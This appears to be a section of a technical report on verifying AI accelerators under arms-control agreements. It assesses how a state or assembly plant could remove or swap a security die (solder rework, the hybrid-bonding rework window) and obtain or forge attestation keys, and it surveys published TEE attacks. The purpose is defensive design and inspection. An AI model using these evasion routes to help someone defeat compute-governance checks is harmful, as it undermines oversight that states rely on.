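The best measured yields for replacing a die on silicon come from physics experiments. Detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider track particles with modules made of a sheet of silicon sensors and up to 16 readout chips mounted on it. *Pixel Vertex Detectors* reports that each chip in the ATLAS experiment has about 3,000 bumps, and that solder bumps are about 25 micrometres across. A 3-millimetre security die would have about as many joints, of similar size.

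Wermes's *Pixel Detectors* reports that 10 to 15 percent of ATLAS modules arrived with a chip that had too many bad joints and needed replacing. Replacement succeeded 99 percent of the time with solder and 80 percent with indium, a softer metal. Wermes attributes the difference mostly to the flatter shape of indium bumps, which makes leftover dirt more harmful. The review covers about 1,300 modules, so these success rates are probably based on 130 to 200 replacements.

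The CMS experiment used indium bumps. In *Building CMS Pixel Barrel Detectur Modules*, König, Hörmann and colleagues report replacing 71 chips, of which 60 were good. That is about 85 percent, though a sample of 71 is consistent with a long-run rate of about 74 to 91 percent. The team also replaced all 16 chips on one module with almost perfect results. *Development of an Indium Bump Bond Process for Silicon Pixel Detectors* describes the tool they used to lift the faulty chips. It reports that joints on replaced chips did not reach the yield of the original ones, and that no repair was possible once the module had been glued to its base plate.

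These results show that replacing a die with thousands of fine solder joints on silicon can be reliable when nothing obstructs access to it. The obstacles in an accelerator package are therefore mainly the resin and the neighbouring dies, and the detector teams faced neither. They worked on bare modules before any glue was applied, with tools they had designed for the purpose. Their joints were also more widely spaced. ATLAS pixels measure 50 by 400 micrometres, giving about 50 joints per square millimetre, compared with about 330 for micro-bumps on a 55-micrometre grid.

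A detector can also tolerate faults that might stop an accelerator. A dead pixel leaves a tiny blind spot, but a dead wire between a security die and a compute die could prevent the two from communicating. König and colleagues rated a replacement excellent if fewer than 12 of the chip's 4,160 joints were bad. *Production and Integration of the ATLAS Insertable B-Layer* (2018), on a later ATLAS detector, sets the limit at 1 percent of pixels failing.

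Success on a few samples also doesn't guarantee success on many. *The CMS Phase-1 Pixel Detector Upgrade* (2020) reports a yield of 87 percent for trial modules, which fell to 30 percent in early production because debris from cutting the wafers was damaging the chips. The yield rose above 90 percent after the team found the cause and reworked failing modules. In the first batches for the later ATLAS detector, so many joints failed that production stopped until the team had solved the problem. A state that had practised on a dozen AI accelerators could likewise see many failures in its first thousand, which it would have to explain if it were acting covertly.

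### How thousands of joints multiply small risks

Suppose a replacement die needs *n* joints, each of which works with probability *p*, and that failures are independent. The chance that every joint works is

*p*ⁿ.

If a package has 5,000 joints and each has a 99.99 percent chance of working, all of them will work in about 61 percent of packages. At 99.999 percent per joint, the share rises to 95 percent. Wermes reports one bad joint in 10,000 for new ATLAS modules. At that rate, about four in ten packages would fail if each needed 5,000 working joints. IBM's separable joints had a yield of just over 99.9 percent, so far more packages would fail with them.

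The calculation is pessimistic because a die can usually still work after losing some of its joints. Many joints carry power or ground in parallel, so if one fails, the others in its group can take over. Links between dies often have spare signal connections too. *2.5D Packages*, a presentation by proteanTecs, which sells chip-monitoring technology, describes a system that detects weakening bumps in memory connections and switches to spares at the next start-up. The table shows the effect of adding one spare to every group of 100 signal joints, assuming the spare can replace any joint in its group.

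| Success rate per joint | Working packages, no spares | Working packages, one spare per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.7% | 79% |
| 99.99% | 61% | 99.7% |
| 99.999% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Spares added to improve factory yield thus also help an attacker who does mediocre work, though some of them may already be in use. *DT-MATCH* (2026), a paper on choosing which dies to assemble together, points out that a die's connections can differ in their number of defects and remaining spare capacity. If the interposer's side of a link had used up its spares at the factory, a new security die would need nearly perfect joints there.

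Real failures also cluster. König and colleagues found that replaced chips had either fewer than 12 bad joints or around 1,000. If their 11 failed chips each had 1,000 bad joints, the average over all 71 would be about 155 per chip. That many faults on every chip would have ruined them all, but the faults were concentrated on a few chips, so 60 were good. Clustering raises the attacker's yield for a given number of bad joints. It also makes spares less useful, because a patch of dirt that lifts one side of a die can disable both a connection and its spare.

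The number of joints that matter could also be much smaller than 5,000. If a security die needed only 300 signal joints, and each had a 99.99 percent chance of working, all 300 would work 97 percent of the time, even without spares. But if the attacker's heating also melted 5,000 joints under a memory stack, and each was as likely to fail, the chance that all 10,000 joints worked would drop to 37 percent.

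Joint yield is only one part of rework yield, the share of attempts after which the whole package still works. That is the product of the success rates at every stage:

*Y* = *Y*(open) × *Y*(remove) × *Y*(clean) × *Y*(join) × *Y*(close).

If opening, removing, cleaning and closing each succeeded 95 percent of the time, and joining succeeded 61 percent of the time, the rework yield would be about 49 percent. With joining at 99.7 percent, it would be 81 percent. These stage yields are assumptions, since nobody has published measurements for an accelerator. Under these assumptions, once the link has spares, an attacker gains more from better opening and removal than from better soldering.

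### The report of recoverable memory stacks

*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an April 2025 report from the chip-industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), seems to show that companies already take dies out of 2.5D packages in large numbers. It describes a way around US export controls on high-bandwidth memory. The controls covered memory stacks sold separately, but companies could still send China a chip containing them if its performance was below a set limit. According to the report, the distributor CoAsia Electronics shipped Samsung memory to the chip-design company Faraday, which had the packaging company SPIL put it in a package with a cheap logic die. Buyers in China could then recover the memory by desoldering it.

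Patel and colleagues are guessing about the solder, writing that "we think" the packages used very weak low-temperature solder to make extraction easy. They cite a sharp rise in CoAsia's revenue after the controls took effect, which fits their account but doesn't show how the packages were assembled or taken apart. Five months later, in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) called the chips non-functional and said they believed the trade had stopped after SemiAnalysis exposed it. Both articles come from the same firm, and no independent confirmation appears to have been published. Neither article gives the share of memory stacks that survived.

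Even if the whole account is right, it describes a much easier job than removing a security die. Whoever designed those packages wanted the memory to come out, and could have chosen solder and resin that made this easier. The buyers wanted only the memory and could throw away the logic die, the interposer and the substrate. Someone removing a security die usually wants to keep the rest of the package, which is the valuable part. The closest parallel is an owner who wants the genuine security die to keep working elsewhere, but that owner also has to keep the accelerator working.

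The report raises a greater concern about packaging plants. A plant that cooperated with the future owner could attach security dies with weak solder and soft resin, and the finished accelerators would look normal and pass every electrical test. Comparing the security die's circuits with a published design would not reveal this. Inspectors would also have to take apart a random sample of packages and check that the solder and resin matched the specification.

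### Design choices that make replacement harder

The simplest measure is to choose a resin that does not soften enough to help with removal and apply it continuously between the security die and its neighbours. Force or chemicals strong enough to free one die would then be more likely to damage the others. But a stiffer resin can put more stress on large packages, where cracking and bending are already problems, so the manufacturer would have to test it through many heating and cooling cycles.

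The solder under the security die should have a melting point at least as high as that of the solder under the memory stacks. Otherwise, an attacker could free the security die while the other joints stayed solid. Placing the die close to the memory instead of in an empty corner also makes it harder to heat alone. Placing it under the compute die would protect it even better, because the attacker would have to remove and then reattach the most valuable part of the package.

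The number of essential joints also matters. Suppose the factory achieves 99.9999 percent yield per joint on clean new parts and an attacker achieves 99.99 percent on used ones. With 5,000 essential joints and no spares, the factory loses 0.5 percent of its packages at this step and the attacker loses 39 percent. With 20,000, the factory loses 2 percent and the attacker 86 percent. An attacker's counterfeit can ignore joints that carry signals it doesn't need, so those joints don't count as essential. Without spares, one joint failing in service could also stop an honest owner's accelerator. One compromise is to keep the spares but have the compute die record which ones are in use, since an unexplained change might indicate a new die. Electrical fingerprints of the joints could serve the same purpose.

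All these measures also make the manufacturer's own repairs harder. If 1 percent of security dies proved faulty after assembly, the manufacturer would lose 1 percent of its packages, along with the good compute dies and memory in them. Thorough testing before assembly reduces that loss. Manufacturers that already scrap packages with a faulty die would lose little by making the joint permanent.

If the security die were an interlock, carrying signals that the compute die needs, removing it would also break those connections. An attacker could try to restore them with a piece of silicon containing only wires, which would be much easier to make than a working counterfeit. This would be enough unless the compute die also ran a cryptographic check on the security die.

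## Judging whether a hybrid-bonded die can be separated

An attacker can't free a hybrid-bonded die by melting the joint, because the joint has no solder and its copper melts at 1,085 °C, a temperature that would destroy the chip. Manufacturers therefore call these bonds permanent, which is fairly accurate for a finished package, but for a short time during assembly the bond is weak enough to undo. A permanent bond also doesn't stop an attacker who is willing to destroy the security die.

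### How the bond forms

*Hybrid & Fusion Bonding* (Pleschke and Dragoi, 2026) describes the process for whole wafers. The steps come in the same order when a single die is attached to a wafer.

1. The manufacturer coats each surface with an insulator, usually silicon oxide, and polishes it until its roughness is below 0.5 nanometres. The polishing leaves the copper pads 3 to 5 nanometres lower than the insulator around them.
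2. A plasma, or electrically charged gas, makes the surfaces reactive. Without this step, the later heating would have to exceed 1,000 °C.
3. A machine aligns the two parts and presses them together at one point, at room temperature. The contact then spreads outwards by itself and squeezes out the air. Only the insulators touch at this stage.
4. One to two hours at 300 to 400 °C strengthens the bond between the insulators and joins the copper.

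The patent application *DEBONDING REPAIR DEVICES* (2024) explains how the bond forms. Each surface carries a film of water a few molecules thick. On contact, the two films hold the parts together through hydrogen bonds, which are weak attractions between molecules. Covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, then replace the hydrogen bonds, slowly at room temperature and quickly when the parts are hot.

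The copper joins when heated because it expands more than the oxide around it, by 16.6 parts per million per degree compared with 4.4, according to *Low-Temperature Cu/SiO2 Hybrid Bonding with Low Contact Resistance Using (111)-Oriented Cu Surfaces*. By Pleschke and Dragoi's rule of thumb, a pad rises about 1 nanometre per micrometre of thickness for every 50 degrees of warming, so a pad 1 micrometre thick would rise about 5.6 nanometres when heated to 300 °C. That is enough to close its side of the gap and press against the opposite pad.

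*Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding* (Woychik, Abdilla and colleagues, 2026) states that the mechanical bond forms before the electrical one. Until the dies are heated, the security die is stuck to its neighbour but has no working electrical connection to it.

### How strong the bond is

Bond energy measures how much work it takes to pull a joint apart, in joules per square metre. Separation creates two new surfaces, so an article in Chip Scale Review (2024) defines bond energy *γ* as half the fracture energy *G*, the total work per unit area of joint. The usual test pushes a thin blade between two bonded wafers and measures how far the crack runs ahead of it. For two identical wafers,

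*γ* = 3*Et*³*b*² / 32*L*⁴,

where *E* is the stiffness of the silicon, *t* the thickness of each wafer, *b* the thickness of the blade and *L* the length of the crack. A stronger bond gives a shorter crack. Because the length enters as a fourth power, a 5 percent error in measuring it changes the result by about 20 percent. Humidity matters too, since water attacks the silicon–oxygen links at the tip of the crack and lets it creep forward.

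The blade test works on wafers because they have bevelled edges. *Oxide-Oxide Thermocompression Direct Bonding Technologies with Capillary Self-Assembly* points out that ordinary chips don't have them. A test described in Chip Scale Review instead involves pressing a sharp tip into the joint and measuring the area that comes loose.

In *Temporary Direct Bonding by Low Temperature Deposited SiO2 for Chiplet Applications*, Onishi, Kitagawa and colleagues used the blade test in dry nitrogen and measured a bond energy of 2.21 joules per square metre for oxide-bonded wafers before heating. The energy rose with the heating temperature up to 250 °C and then levelled off. In *Assessment of the Risk of Crack Formation at a Hybrid Bonding Interface*, Le and Choa (2024) collected values for heated joints, including ones that use silicon carbonitride, a newer insulator.

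| Joint | Heating | Bond energy (J/m²) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxide to oxide, wafers | None | 2.21 | Onishi and colleagues |
| Silicon carbonitride to itself | 200–250 °C | 1.4–2.5 | Le and Choa |
| Silicon carbonitride to itself | 300 °C | Up to 3 | Le and Choa |
| Copper to copper | 300 °C | Up to 12 | Le and Choa |

These figures come from different laboratories, and some may halve the fracture energy while others don't, so a factor of two between rows means little. Bonds on single dies can also be much weaker than bonds on wafers. Chip Scale Review reports only 0.53 to 0.58 for single dies, which the team attributes partly to the wait between activating the surfaces and joining them.

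All of these energies are small. At 2.21 joules per square metre, separating a security die 3 millimetres on a side takes about 40 microjoules, roughly the work of lifting a 4-gram weight by 1 millimetre. A finished joint with one-fifth of its area copper, at 12 joules per square metre, and the rest silicon carbonitride, at 3 joules per square metre, would average 4.8 joules per square metre, about twice the unheated value for oxide.

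A finished bond is therefore hard to undo mostly because of the path a crack would take. Before heating, the joint is the weakest layer, so a crack started at its edge tends to stay inside it. After heating, the joint may be as strong as the silicon and the brittle wiring layers on either side, and the crack can turn into one of the dies. More heat doesn't help either. Le and Choa's simulations suggest that at 350 °C the expanding copper can push the insulators apart, but this would produce scattered cracks and leave the copper pads joined.

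### Removing a die before heating

Adeia, a US company that licenses hybrid-bonding technology, reports that a manufacturer can remove and replace a die before the heating step. According to its paper *Reworkable Die-to-Wafer Hybrid Bonding Processes Enable Higher-Yield Semiconductor Integration*, this is possible for up to seven days at room temperature, or for a month or more at −20 °C because cold slows the chemistry. Adeia removed dies by starting a crack at the edge with a thin blade or by pulling on a metal stud glued to the back. The replacements had electrical yields of about 95 to 100 percent, similar to dies bonded for the first time.

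The underlying paper is *Reworkable Die-to-Wafer Hybrid Bonding Process*. The programme of the 2026 Electronic Components and Technology Conference (ECTC) lists it for 29 May, with nine authors, all from Adeia. Nobody outside the company appears to have published a replication. Adeia doesn't state in its summary how many dies the team replaced. Even if the team had replaced 20 dies and all 20 had worked, the long-run yield could still be as low as 86 percent.

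Independent work supports the general idea. Onishi and colleagues write that manufacturers commonly separate unheated oxide-bonded wafers with little force, for example to check alignment on trial wafers. *Emerging Copper-to-Copper Bonding Techniques*, a 2025 review, describes experiments in which the bond energy *E* of stored wafers grew with time *t* as

*E*(*t*) = *a*(1 − e^(−*bt*)),

where *a* is the final strength and *b* sets how quickly the bond approaches it. A bond that strengthens in this way would leave a limited time for rework, as Adeia reports.

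Wang and See are more sceptical in their 2025 patent, *Procedure to enable die rework for hybrid bonding*. They describe the bond as strong from the moment of contact, and warn that prying off dies 300 micrometres thick or less breaks them and scatters debris over the wafer and the machine. They propose a coating up to 100 nanometres thick that keeps the surfaces from bonding. The die sticks to the coating while the manufacturer inspects it, and gentle heating then drives the coating off. If this works, a plant could remove dies even without Adeia's method.

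So a capable plant can probably remove a die before heating, although Adeia is the only source for the seven-day limit and the yields. Adeia says that nobody can separate the parts after the bond is finished without damaging them. This claim carries some weight because the company would profit from a way to rework finished parts.

### Who controls the plant between contact and heating

If inspectors check every security die, watch a machine place it on its compute die, and then leave, the assembly plant could use the rework period, which lasts up to a week, to lift off the genuine dies, attach counterfeits and heat the wafer. The finished joints would look like any others, and the bond would then be too strong for an inspector to lift off a counterfeit and examine it without destroying the accelerator.

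This swap could involve many accelerators at once. A 300-millimetre wafer holds about 60 of the largest compute dies, and a standard carrier box holds 25 wafers, so one box in a freezer could contain the compute dies of about 1,500 accelerators.

The rework period matters when inspectors rely on a check made before heating. An unsupervised plant could attach counterfeit dies from the start, so it wouldn't need to swap them in later. Inspectors can't use an electrical check instead during this period, because the copper hasn't joined yet, so the compute die can't exchange signals with the security die.

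The remedy is mostly procedural. Inspectors could keep each wafer under seal or continuous observation from placement until heating ends, limit the length of that period, and treat unexplained cold storage as a warning sign. After heating, they could test every security die electrically. If the device keys are generated and registered only then, a genuine die removed earlier would have no registered key.

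Who runs the plant during those hours or days therefore matters more than whether the finished bond's energy is 2 or 5 joules per square metre.

### Bonds designed to release

Manufacturers design some direct bonds to survive heating but still be separable, so that they can hold a wafer or a set of dies on a temporary carrier. Onishi and colleagues made one from oxide deposited at only 150 °C, which absorbs water from the air. When they heated the bonded parts, the water escaped and formed voids along the joint. Single dies bonded this way had a bond energy of 1.92 joules per square metre after heating to 250 °C, below the 2.21 that the team used as its limit for easy separation.

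Another kind has a release layer that responds to infrared light. *Cost efficient Infrared Laser debonding technology enabled by Si carrier reuse* (Chancerel, Suhard and colleagues, 2025) assesses a process that uses an infrared laser to free a wafer from a silicon carrier. The manufacturer can then reuse the carrier instead of grinding it away.

Neither result shows that an owner could release an ordinary hybrid bond, because the manufacturer has to build the weakness in beforehand. But a dishonest plant might build such a weakness under the security die, just as it might use weak solder under a die on micro-bumps. The plant would have to make the copper connections work despite the release layer, which nobody appears to have demonstrated.

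Inspectors might not see such a layer from outside. Onishi and colleagues scanned their joints with an acoustic microscope, which uses sound to find voids. The scan showed large voids, but an electron microscope revealed a gap too thin for the scan to detect in an area that had looked bonded. Inspectors would have to cut through a random sample of finished packages and examine the joint.

### Two meanings of irreversible

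An "irreversible" bond can mean that nobody can recover the original die intact, or that nobody can put a new die in its place. The evidence for the first claim is much better than for the second, and each claim, if true, rules out a different attack.

An owner who wants to move the genuine security die to a laboratory bench needs both dies to survive separation, but no published method achieves this once the bonded dies have been heated. The owner can grind away the security die and save the compute die, or grind away the compute die and perhaps save the security die with its key. Neither option helps a covert attacker, because destroying the security die stops a registered key from signing, and destroying the compute die leaves no accelerator to use in secret, even if the key can still sign.

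An owner who wants to fit a counterfeit die can destroy the original, as long as the surface underneath can still take a new die. An overt attacker whose accelerator runs without its security die needs neither the original nor a replacement.

| Situation | Can the genuine die come off working? | Can the compute die work afterwards? | Can a new die take its place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before heating, at the plant | Yes, according to Adeia | Yes | Yes, with 95–100% electrical yield |
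| After heating, security die on top | No known method | Probably, in a fail-open design | Not shown; needs chip-factory equipment |
| After heating, security die underneath | No known method | Only if the attacker rebuilds its power and signal connections | Not shown; also needs new vertical wiring |

### Grinding away a top die

A security die hybrid-bonded on top of the compute die is in some ways easier to destroy than one attached with micro-bumps. Lee, Nam and colleagues removed the moulding compound above the dies in a Samsung test package so that a heat sink could touch the bare silicon (*Extremely Large 3.5D Heterogeneous Integration for the Next-Generation Packaging Technology*). In a similar package, an attacker who removed the heat sink would expose the back of the security die, with no underfill in the way.

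Laboratories already remove top dies destructively. The team in Chip Scale Review ground down the silicon of the top dies and etched away the rest to reach the joint for strength tests. Their samples didn't have to work as chips afterwards, so the work shows only that the silicon can be removed. An attacker who goes as far as the joint has little margin for error, because the copper pads in Le and Choa's model are 2 micrometres thick and the compute die's wiring lies just beyond them. But an overt attacker can stop earlier, once the security die's circuits no longer work, provided the damage doesn't short-circuit the compute die's power supply.

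Fitting a new die is much harder, because the attacker has to restore a surface that the factory made before it cut the wafer into dies. To do this, they have to deposit fresh insulator, form new copper pads and polish them to within a few nanometres of the right depth. Woychik and colleagues say that even a layer of contamination one molecule thick can prevent a proper bond. They also say that hybrid bonding requires the ability to make chip wiring, which most packaging plants have traditionally lacked. They describe a commercial bonding machine that places dies to within 200 nanometres. Adeia (2023) also lists a clean room of roughly class ISO 6 as a requirement.

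Heat is a further obstacle if the compute die is still in its package. Hybrid bonding usually takes 300 to 400 °C, far above the roughly 217 °C at which the package's solder melts. Le and Choa's simulations indicate that joining more than 90 percent of the copper area takes over 200 °C, which leaves a very narrow range below the solder's melting point. Lower bonding temperatures could widen that range, and the ECTC programme also lists an Intel paper on hybrid bonding at ultra-low temperatures. Heating would also bend the package. Lee and colleagues measured 135 micrometres of bending at 240 °C in their moulded module of dies and interposer.

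A state could avoid both problems by taking the compute die out of the package first. Pleschke and Dragoi describe wafer reconstitution, in which a manufacturer places separate dies on a carrier, fills the gaps between them with oxide or another material, and processes them together like a new wafer. This could give used compute dies the flat surface that bonding needs. The state would then have to attach a new security die and assemble the result with an interposer, memory stacks and a substrate.

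This amounts to building a new accelerator around a used compute die. It would make no sense for a company, but it might for a state that can't make advanced compute dies, though it has older chip factories and a packaging industry. The copper pads are micrometres wide, so forming them doesn't require the most advanced lithography.

If a counterfeit needed only a few hundred of the original connections, the attacker might not have to make a surface fit for hybrid bonding. They could instead add a layer of wiring that spreads the pads for those connections further apart, then attach the new die with solder. They would still have to expose the right pads without damage. A designer can block this method by making the compute die depend on many thousands of the connections.

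The claim that a new die cannot replace the old one therefore depends on how much money and skill the replacement would take. No physical law prevents it, although nobody appears to have demonstrated it publicly.

### Putting the security die underneath

AMD's original V-Cache processors, which TechSearch International (2025) lists as a production use of hybrid bonding, had a memory die on top of the processor die. An attacker would reach a security die in that position first. Putting the security die underneath makes the attack much harder, because the compute die then covers the security die and draws its power and data through it.

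Lee and colleagues built a stack with this shape. They bonded a smaller die beneath a larger one with copper pads 4 micrometres apart, filled the space around the smaller die with oxide, and polished the underside to expose vertical connections running through it. They then added wiring and about 170,000 micro-bumps, soldered the stack to an interposer, and surrounded the joints with underfill. Both dies were test dies without real computing circuits.

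To grind away the lower die in such a stack, an attacker would first have to free the stack from the interposer, which involves all the difficulties of removing a die from underfill. Grinding would then destroy the vertical connections that power the compute die, so even a fail-open design would not run. The attacker would have to bond on a substitute with vertical connections in the same places, rebuild the wiring and bumps beneath it, and solder the stack back onto the interposer. Even a substitute containing only wires would need the same precise bond.

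The solder step alone could make the attempt fail. If each of the 170,000 joints had a 99.99 percent chance of working and all were essential, about 17 would fail in a typical package, and almost no package would work. One spare for every 100 joints would raise the share of working packages to about 92 percent. Many joints in a real accelerator would carry power in parallel, so the actual share would probably fall between these two figures.

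This position also keeps the security die out of the path between the compute die and the cooler. But a fault in the security die or its bond can ruin the compute die above it, and the manufacturer can't replace either die after heating. Packages of this kind also need more development. All 30 Samsung test packages passed 700 cycles between −40 and 125 °C, but 27 had cracked underfill after 1,000 cycles. Their electrical connections still worked.

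The stacking order protects only against removal. An attacker could still switch off the security die without removing it, unless it also worked as an interlock, with the compute die's signals passing through the security die's working circuits instead of along plain wires.

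## Judging whether a replacement could forge attestations

Even if an attacker copies every circuit in a security die and attaches the copy to an accelerator with every joint working, the verifier will still reject its attestations, because the copy doesn't hold a key that appears on the register. Publishing the design for auditors therefore helps a counterfeiter less than it might seem to.

An attacker who has a registered key doesn't need to copy the security die, because any computer that holds the key can produce the same signatures. If the compute die runs without its security die, the attacker could grind the security die away and answer the verifier from an ordinary server. The risk of forgery therefore depends mostly on who can get a registered key and how many accelerators one key can cover.

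### Where a registered key could come from

*ZTEE*, an essay by the Ethereum research organisation Flashbots, follows a signing key from chip design to use. It identifies two obvious weaknesses. Someone in the supply chain could hold a copy of the key, and the service that vouches for keys could vouch for a false one. The table adds the other ways to get a key that the verifier accepts.

| Source of the key | Who could use it | Keys obtained | Does making the key inside the die prevent it? |
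|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction from a genuine die | The owner, after delivery | One per die attacked | No |
| A copy kept when the key was loaded | Whoever loaded the keys | Possibly every key loaded | Yes |
| A false entry in the register | The registrar | As many as the registrar adds | No |
| A key shared by many devices | Anyone who breaks into one of them | One, which covers them all | Yes, if each die makes its own |
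| Predictable random numbers | Whoever sabotaged the generator | Every key it made | No |
| Breaking the signature scheme | Anyone with the public register | Every key on it | No |

Many manufacturers create the key outside the chip and then load it, for instance by burning it into fuses, tiny links that an electric current permanently alters. Flashbots gives a secret in Intel's SGX security technology as an example. Whoever creates such a key can keep a copy. Copying the key leaves the chip unchanged, so no inspection of the chip would reveal it, whereas a scan might find a malicious circuit on the silicon.

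In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) notes that vendors of current attestation hardware know each device's attestation key or the secret from which the device derives it. This is acceptable to a cloud customer who trusts Intel or AMD, but a state would probably not accept it from a rival's chip maker.

A dishonest registrar could make a pair of keys on a laptop and enter the public key in the register as if it came from a security die, without stealing anything. Separate copies of the register, published by each state, would expose a later change but not an entry that was false from the start. Comparing the number of registered keys with the number of security dies made can reveal such entries. If inspectors saw a plant make 100,000 security dies and the register lists 100,050 keys, at least 50 keys have no die. The count has to include scrapped packages, because a package with a broken memory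 stack may still contain a working security die with a valid key.

The signature scheme is a longer-term concern. The register publishes every public key, so anyone who could calculate secret keys from public ones could forge attestations for any die without touching it. Accelerators may stay in use for years, and Petrie and Aarne would ideally use signatures that a quantum computer could not break.

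### Keys made inside the die

If the die generates its own key and cannot export it, there is no loading step at which someone could copy the key. Flashbots suggests wiring the key's storage so that its only input comes from the random number generator. An auditor could check for this wiring in the published design and then look for it in a finished chip.

The die then depends on its random number generator. Suppose a saboteur altered the generator so that it could produce only 2⁴⁰ different keys, about 1.1 trillion. Someone who knew about the change and tested a million keys a second could try them all in about 13 days. Flashbots says a verifier can sample the generator's output and check its distribution. That would catch a generator that favours certain values, but not one that stretches a short secret into numbers that look random, so auditors would have to find the altered circuit.

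When the die makes its key also matters. Flashbots says that as many as ten parties may handle a chip during packaging and testing, so it prefers to generate the key late, perhaps only when the operator receives the chip. But under an arms-control agreement, the operator is the one suspected of cheating, and it could then register a key from any device. The safest time is after the package is complete and before it leaves the plant, with inspectors connected directly to the accelerator while its die makes the key and signs a first challenge.

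Existing accelerators generate some of their keys on the chip. *EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on confidential computing for AI, describes how Nvidia's Hopper chips derive an attestation key from measurements of their boot hardware at each start. The chip then signs the public half of that key with a device identity key embedded in the chip, so a counterfeit that keeps working across restarts would need the identity key.

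### What a physically unclonable function adds

Flashbots warns that a key stored in blown fuses is hard to defend against someone with physical access, because the fuses are fairly large features. A physical unclonable function (PUF) leaves no pattern of blown fuses to read while the chip is off.

Flashbots bases the security of physically unclonable functions (PUFs) on three claims: no factory can make two identical PUFs, reading the structure closely enough to learn the secret destroys it, and the variation between chips is random enough to make a strong key. Manufacturers can test the first and third claims by measuring many chips. The second is harder to establish because it must hold for every method of reading a chip, including unpublished ones.

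The name "physically unclonable function" (PUF) can mislead, because an attacker may be able to copy the key it produces even if the physical structure is impossible to copy. If the attacker reads the key while the die is using it, a counterfeit can store the key in ordinary memory and doesn't need a PUF. A PUF also doesn't prevent false entries in the register or relay attacks.

Petrie and Aarne note that rebuilding a key from a PUF may take seconds, so an enclosure with a PUF in its wall may respond too slowly to some attacks unless it also has active sensors, which respond within milliseconds. Flashbots recommends combining a key from a random number generator with one from a PUF, so that an attacker has to obtain both.

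### Attacks on commercial attestation hardware

Nobody has published an attempt to extract a key from a security die in an accelerator package. The nearest evidence comes from trusted execution environments (TEEs), protected areas of ordinary server processors that can sign a statement about the software they are running. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

AMD's products have the longest record of attacks on attestation, which Shen and Qin (2026) recount in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*. The first versions used one fixed key per chip. In 2019, researchers showed that an attacker could roll back to old, flawed firmware, take the key, and forge attestations for any firmware version. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren et al., 2021) describes a physical attack that obtained secret keys or seeds from three generations of AMD processors.

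AMD had by then introduced keys that depend on the firmware version. In simplified form, the chip starts from a secret root seed *s*₂₅₅ and repeatedly applies a one-way function *H*:

*s*ₙ₋₁ = *H*(*s*ₙ).

Firmware of version *v* receives only the seed *s*ᵥ, from which it can calculate the seeds of older versions but not newer ones, so an attacker who breaks version 10 can't pose as version 11. This protection depends on keeping the root seed secret, because anyone who has it can calculate all the others. Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using software alone, and could then forge attestations for any firmware version. One of the flaws they used is in start-up code that AMD can't change after manufacture.

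Three physical attacks that appeared in 2025 target the traffic between a processor and its separate memory modules. SecurityWeek reports that WireTap extracted an attestation key from an Intel server whose status was "fully trusted". KU Leuven, the Belgian university that developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, says the attack works on Intel and AMD servers and can leave no trace. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of attack to newer servers.

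An earlier paper had put the cost of observing memory traffic at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues did it for less than $1,000 with second-hand equipment. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* gives a similar figure for WireTap. Two attacks from 2026, Fabricked and BadFuse (Shen and Qin), don't require physical access. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked as forging AMD attestation reports with a success rate of 100 percent.

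| Attack | What it obtained | Access | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buhren and colleagues, 2021 | Secret keys or seeds from AMD processors | Physical | Not compared here |
| WireTap, 2025 | An Intel attestation key | Physical | About $1,000 |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Protected data from Intel and AMD servers | Physical | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | An Intel attestation key, and signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine | Physical | Under $1,000 |
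| Fabricked, 2026 | Forged AMD attestations | Software | None |
| BadFuse, 2026 | The root seed of an AMD processor | Software | None |

The memory attacks exploit a weakness that a security die could avoid. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel moved to weaker memory encryption when it increased protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, and that Intel can't fix this on existing processors with an update. A security die could keep its key and do all its signing in a small memory on its own silicon. Even if the die had to examine gigabytes of accelerator data, the key wouldn't be in that data.

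BadFuse is a more serious warning because the seed was inside the processor and AMD had designed the system specifically to protect it. A small die with a published design would give auditors a better chance of finding such a flaw before production. But if they missed one in the permanent start-up code, every die already built would have that flaw.

### Whether one stolen key covers many devices

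Chuang and colleagues report that with one extracted Intel key they could sign forged statements on any processor. Whether one key defeats the whole system depends on what the verifier checks. Sakurai points out that the manufacturer's certificate ties an attestation key to the identifier of the chip it came from. A forged statement therefore identifies the processor whose key was extracted, wherever the attacker produces it. Many verifiers check only that a statement comes from some genuine, up-to-date processor, and one extracted key is enough to pass that check.

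If a verifier expects answers from 16,000 particular security dies, one stolen key would let the owner forge attestations from only one of them. The owner would have to extract a key for each accelerator it wanted to misuse. This is a strong protection against a slow laboratory method that often ruins the die, but a much weaker one against a software attack like BadFuse, which an owner could repeat on all its machines to extract each chip's different seed.

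Secrets shared by several devices lack even this protection. Chuang and colleagues examined Secret Network, a blockchain whose computers all hold the same master key in protected areas of their Intel processors. By attacking one computer, they obtained the key and could read the whole network's confidential data. Security dies that shared one signing key would have the same flaw, and the harm would grow with the number of accelerators.

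Even if every die has its own key, a verifier that accepts any key with the manufacturer's certificate still relies on a shared secret, the manufacturer's certifying key. Anyone who steals that key can certify new ones. States can avoid this weakness by listing each die's key in a register and closing the register once production ends.

Chuang and colleagues also got past Nvidia's attestation without extracting any key from a graphics chip. They ran AI software outside all protection and presented a genuinely signed attestation from an Nvidia chip in a different computer as their own. They forged the server processor's statement, which should have shown that the chip belonged to that server. With a security die, the verifier therefore needs evidence that a signature is valid and evidence of which compute die it refers to.

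### What the vendors claim to resist

The physical attacks were all outside what the vendors had promised to protect against. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change Intel's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigation, for the same reason. These products protect a customer's data from software on a cloud provider's machines. They rely on the provider to keep attackers away from the hardware, whereas a security die would have to work in a building that the attacker owns.

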